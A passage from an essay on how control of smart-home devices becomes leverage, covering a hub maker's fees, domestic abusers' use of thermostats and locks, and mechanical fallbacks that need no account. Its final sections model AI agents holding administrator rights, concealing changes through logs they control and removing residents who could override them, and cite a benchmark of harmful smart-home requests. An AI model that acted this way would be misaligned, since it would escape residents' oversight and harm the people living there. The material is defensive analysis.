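The outage came from a fault, and some owners soon reported that their devices were working again. A company can also withdraw a service on purpose. *A smart home hub sold once for a flat fee* (Rojas, 2026) describes a hub that controlled lights, thermostats and car chargers in 38,000 households. After its maker went bankrupt, the app began charging $117 a year for functions that had been free. The hub itself had not changed, but it depended on a server that owners now had to pay to use. If every household paid, the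 fees would total about $4.4 million a year.

Whether this was a threat or an ordinary offer depends on the baseline, as with the agent that proposed to restore the heating. A company that has to run servers can reasonably charge new customers for them. But existing customers had paid a flat fee and expected the hub to keep working, so against that baseline they had to pay or lose something they owned. The company could put them in that position, even without malice, because it alone controlled a part that the house couldn't run without.

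Some products avoid this dependence. Fingas (2026) notes in *How to keep your smart home running* that devices can work without the internet if they communicate with their own hub by local signals. Buyers can test this before the warranty expires by unplugging the router for an evening and trying every light, lock and radiator. Even with a local hub, the owner may still need an account with the manufacturer to change a setting or add a resident.

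### Abuse through thermostats, locks and cameras

The closest documented case of leverage through home devices involves people using them against a partner. Bowles's *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* collects accounts from helplines and shelters. One woman's air conditioner switched off after she had turned it on. Another found that the code for her front door changed every day. A third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. Callers said they felt as if they were going crazy.

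Other reports describe similar tactics. Good Morning America mentions a woman whose electronic door locks made her "literally a prisoner in her own home". In the same report, the forensics expert Brian Hill describes abusers who remotely changed the temperature, flicked the lights or switched television channels. Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, studied accounts from victims and from people who knew of such cases, and found abusers using thermostats, hidden cameras and location trackers. Open North (2022) also lists employers and landlords among the people who misuse home devices.

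This evidence is more useful for understanding how the abuse works than for estimating how often it happens. It comes mostly from people who sought help or agreed to an interview, so it leaves out victims who never suspected that a thermostat was being used against them.

Some of this behaviour is harassment without a clear demand, which falls outside Schelling's definition of coercion. But a victim may already know what the abuser wants, such as for them to come back or to stop seeing a friend, without being told again each time the heating goes off. An air conditioner turning off once is trivial, but if it happens every hot night, the victim learns that the abuser controls the house. *A Domestic Violence Dystopia*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that the most effective legal remedies will treat such acts as part of a system of harm and not as isolated misuse of technology.

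### What gave the abuser power

In many homes, one person buys and installs the devices and creates the account. That person becomes the administrator and can invite other residents, limit what they can do and remove them from the account. Alshehri, Ben Salem and Ding (2020) write in *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* that this can give the owner "ultimate power" over a partner in the same household. Manufacturers designed the role for convenience and assumed that the household would agree about the settings.

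Remote access extends that power beyond the home. Someone who has moved out can still use a phone to turn down the heating at three in the morning, without risking an argument. It also makes the abuse deniable, because the victim can't see who turned off the air conditioner. A fault seems a more likely cause, and the abuser can say the victim imagined it.

The victim often can't check who changed the door code, because the record, if the lock keeps one, is in the administrator's account. Hill advises changing every password and door code and resetting the router. That is sensible for someone who holds the accounts, but a resident with limited access may be unable to change the passwords and codes. Resetting the router might cut off the abuser, but if the house depends on a remote server, it could also cut off the resident's own control of the heating. It can also show the abuser that the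 victim has noticed, which may be dangerous.

These powers reinforce each other, so taking away even one would help. If every resident had been able to read the log, the woman whose door code kept changing would have known within a day that somebody was changing it. A button on the lock that cleared the codes would have let her stop it.

However, Pro Builder, citing the New York Times, warns that making it easier to reset who controls a device can also give the wrong people easier access. An abuser who still lives in the home could press the same button and take over the account.

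A reset could disconnect the device from every account and return it to manual operation, without making anyone the new administrator. The thermostat would become an ordinary dial, and the lock would open with a key. Either partner could then adjust the thermostat, but only by hand. The reset button should be on the inside of the door, where a stranger can't reach it, and the reset should erase any recordings and logs on the device so that the person pressing the button doesn't gain access to them. A victim who wants the log as evidence would need to copy it first.

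Like an abuser who controls a smart home, an AI agent that runs one may hold the administrator's rights, have access at every hour and control the records that would expose it. The abuse cases show that people can suffer under this kind of control for a long time without being able to prove it. They don't show that control of a thermostat is enough to make somebody obey, because abusers usually have other means of pressure, including violence, money and shared children.

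### Protections that need no account

A water heater normally has a high-temperature cut-out in addition to its thermostat. A common type contains a small disc made of two metals that expand by different amounts. At perhaps 90°C the disc snaps into a different shape and pushes two contacts apart, which stops the current. On many models a person then has to press a button on the heater to restore the current. Someone who switches on a boiler through a calendar invitation can waste energy, but can't control the cut-out this way, because the disc responds to heat and not to software commands.

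The cut-out protects against too much heat and is useless against too little. A resident can cover both by wiring a simple mechanical thermostat beside the smart one:

heater runs = cut-out closed AND (smart thermostat calls for heat OR mechanical thermostat calls for heat)

An electrician connects the cut-out in series, so it can always stop the heater, and the two thermostats in parallel, so either can start it. If the mechanical thermostat is set to 16°C, the smart one can heat the room above that temperature but can't keep it colder. The same limit applies to an abuser with the app, an agent or a failed server. Someone in the room could turn the mechanical dial down, but the victim could turn it up again. The arrangement fails if the account also controls the boiler's main switch, or if the gas supplier cuts off the gas.

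The same test applies to other devices in the home: what still works if every account belongs to somebody hostile?

| Device | What works without an account | What an account holder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | Inside handle that pulls back the bolt, and a key from outside | See when people come and go |
| Heating | Mechanical thermostat in parallel | Make the room too hot, up to the heater's own limit |
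| Lights | Wall switch that carries the lamp's current | Turn lights off when the switch is on |
| Motorised window | Hand crank and restrictor | Open a narrow gap on a cold night |
| Smoke or carbon monoxide alarm | Own sensor, battery and siren | Send false alerts to phones |
| Camera | Lens cover and plug | Watch until someone notices |

A lock with a keypad or a motor can't hold anyone in by itself if it has a mechanical handle on the inside, but not every home has this protection. If the installer leaves the handle out, or fits a lock that needs a key on both sides, the person with the code decides who leaves. Even with a handle, a camera over the door may keep a victim inside as effectively as a bolt, because the victim is afraid of being seen.

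The camera has the weakest protection in the table. A cover works only if the resident knows where the camera is, and Good Morning America mentions cameras that an abuser hid in smoke detectors.

### What home assistants let agents do

Language-model assistants are now taking over the role of the phone app, with the permissions of whoever set them up. When Nassi and colleagues ran their tests, Gemini's mobile app could control lights, thermostats and locks through Google Home. Google's statement doesn't list which device commands now need confirmation, so residents may want to take a key outside and test whether the assistant asks before unlocking the front door.

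Home Assistant, an open-source program that many enthusiasts run on a computer at home, is more restrictive. It gives language models a separate interface that excludes all administrative tasks, so an agent using it can operate devices but can't create accounts or remove residents. The abuse cases lacked this separation, which causes little inconvenience in everyday use because turning on a lamp doesn't require administrator rights.

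The interface is also easy to avoid. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes researchers who found it too limited and connected their agent to Home Assistant's general programming interface instead, to give the agent more autonomy. As precautions, they wrote each of the agent's tools by hand, let the user revoke access instantly and left critical devices out of the test home. An enthusiast who copies the connection to save time may leave out these precautions, and the agent could then have a privileged user's access to a home with a real lock and boiler.

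*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents on harmful requests from their users in a simulated smart home, where the agents' tools include door locks, cameras and schedules. The requests include harassing a former partner, using the home's controls to press a tenant for rent, and disabling carbon monoxide detectors. A model that refuses these requests helps protect the people they target, especially a tenant who has no say in which assistant the landlord uses. But a landlord can switch to another model or go back to the ordinary app, so the tenant is safer with a detector that no account can disable.

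Administrator rights matter more than any single command. Suppose an assistant may set the heating between 17°C and 22°C and lock the front door, but not unlock it. A resident can live with mistakes inside those limits. If the assistant can also edit the list of residents, it can remove the one person who would have reversed a change to the limits. At least two adults in the home should therefore hold administrator rights that neither the assistant nor another administrator can take away. Someone who lives alone could instead keep a printed recovery code where the assistant's cameras can't read it.
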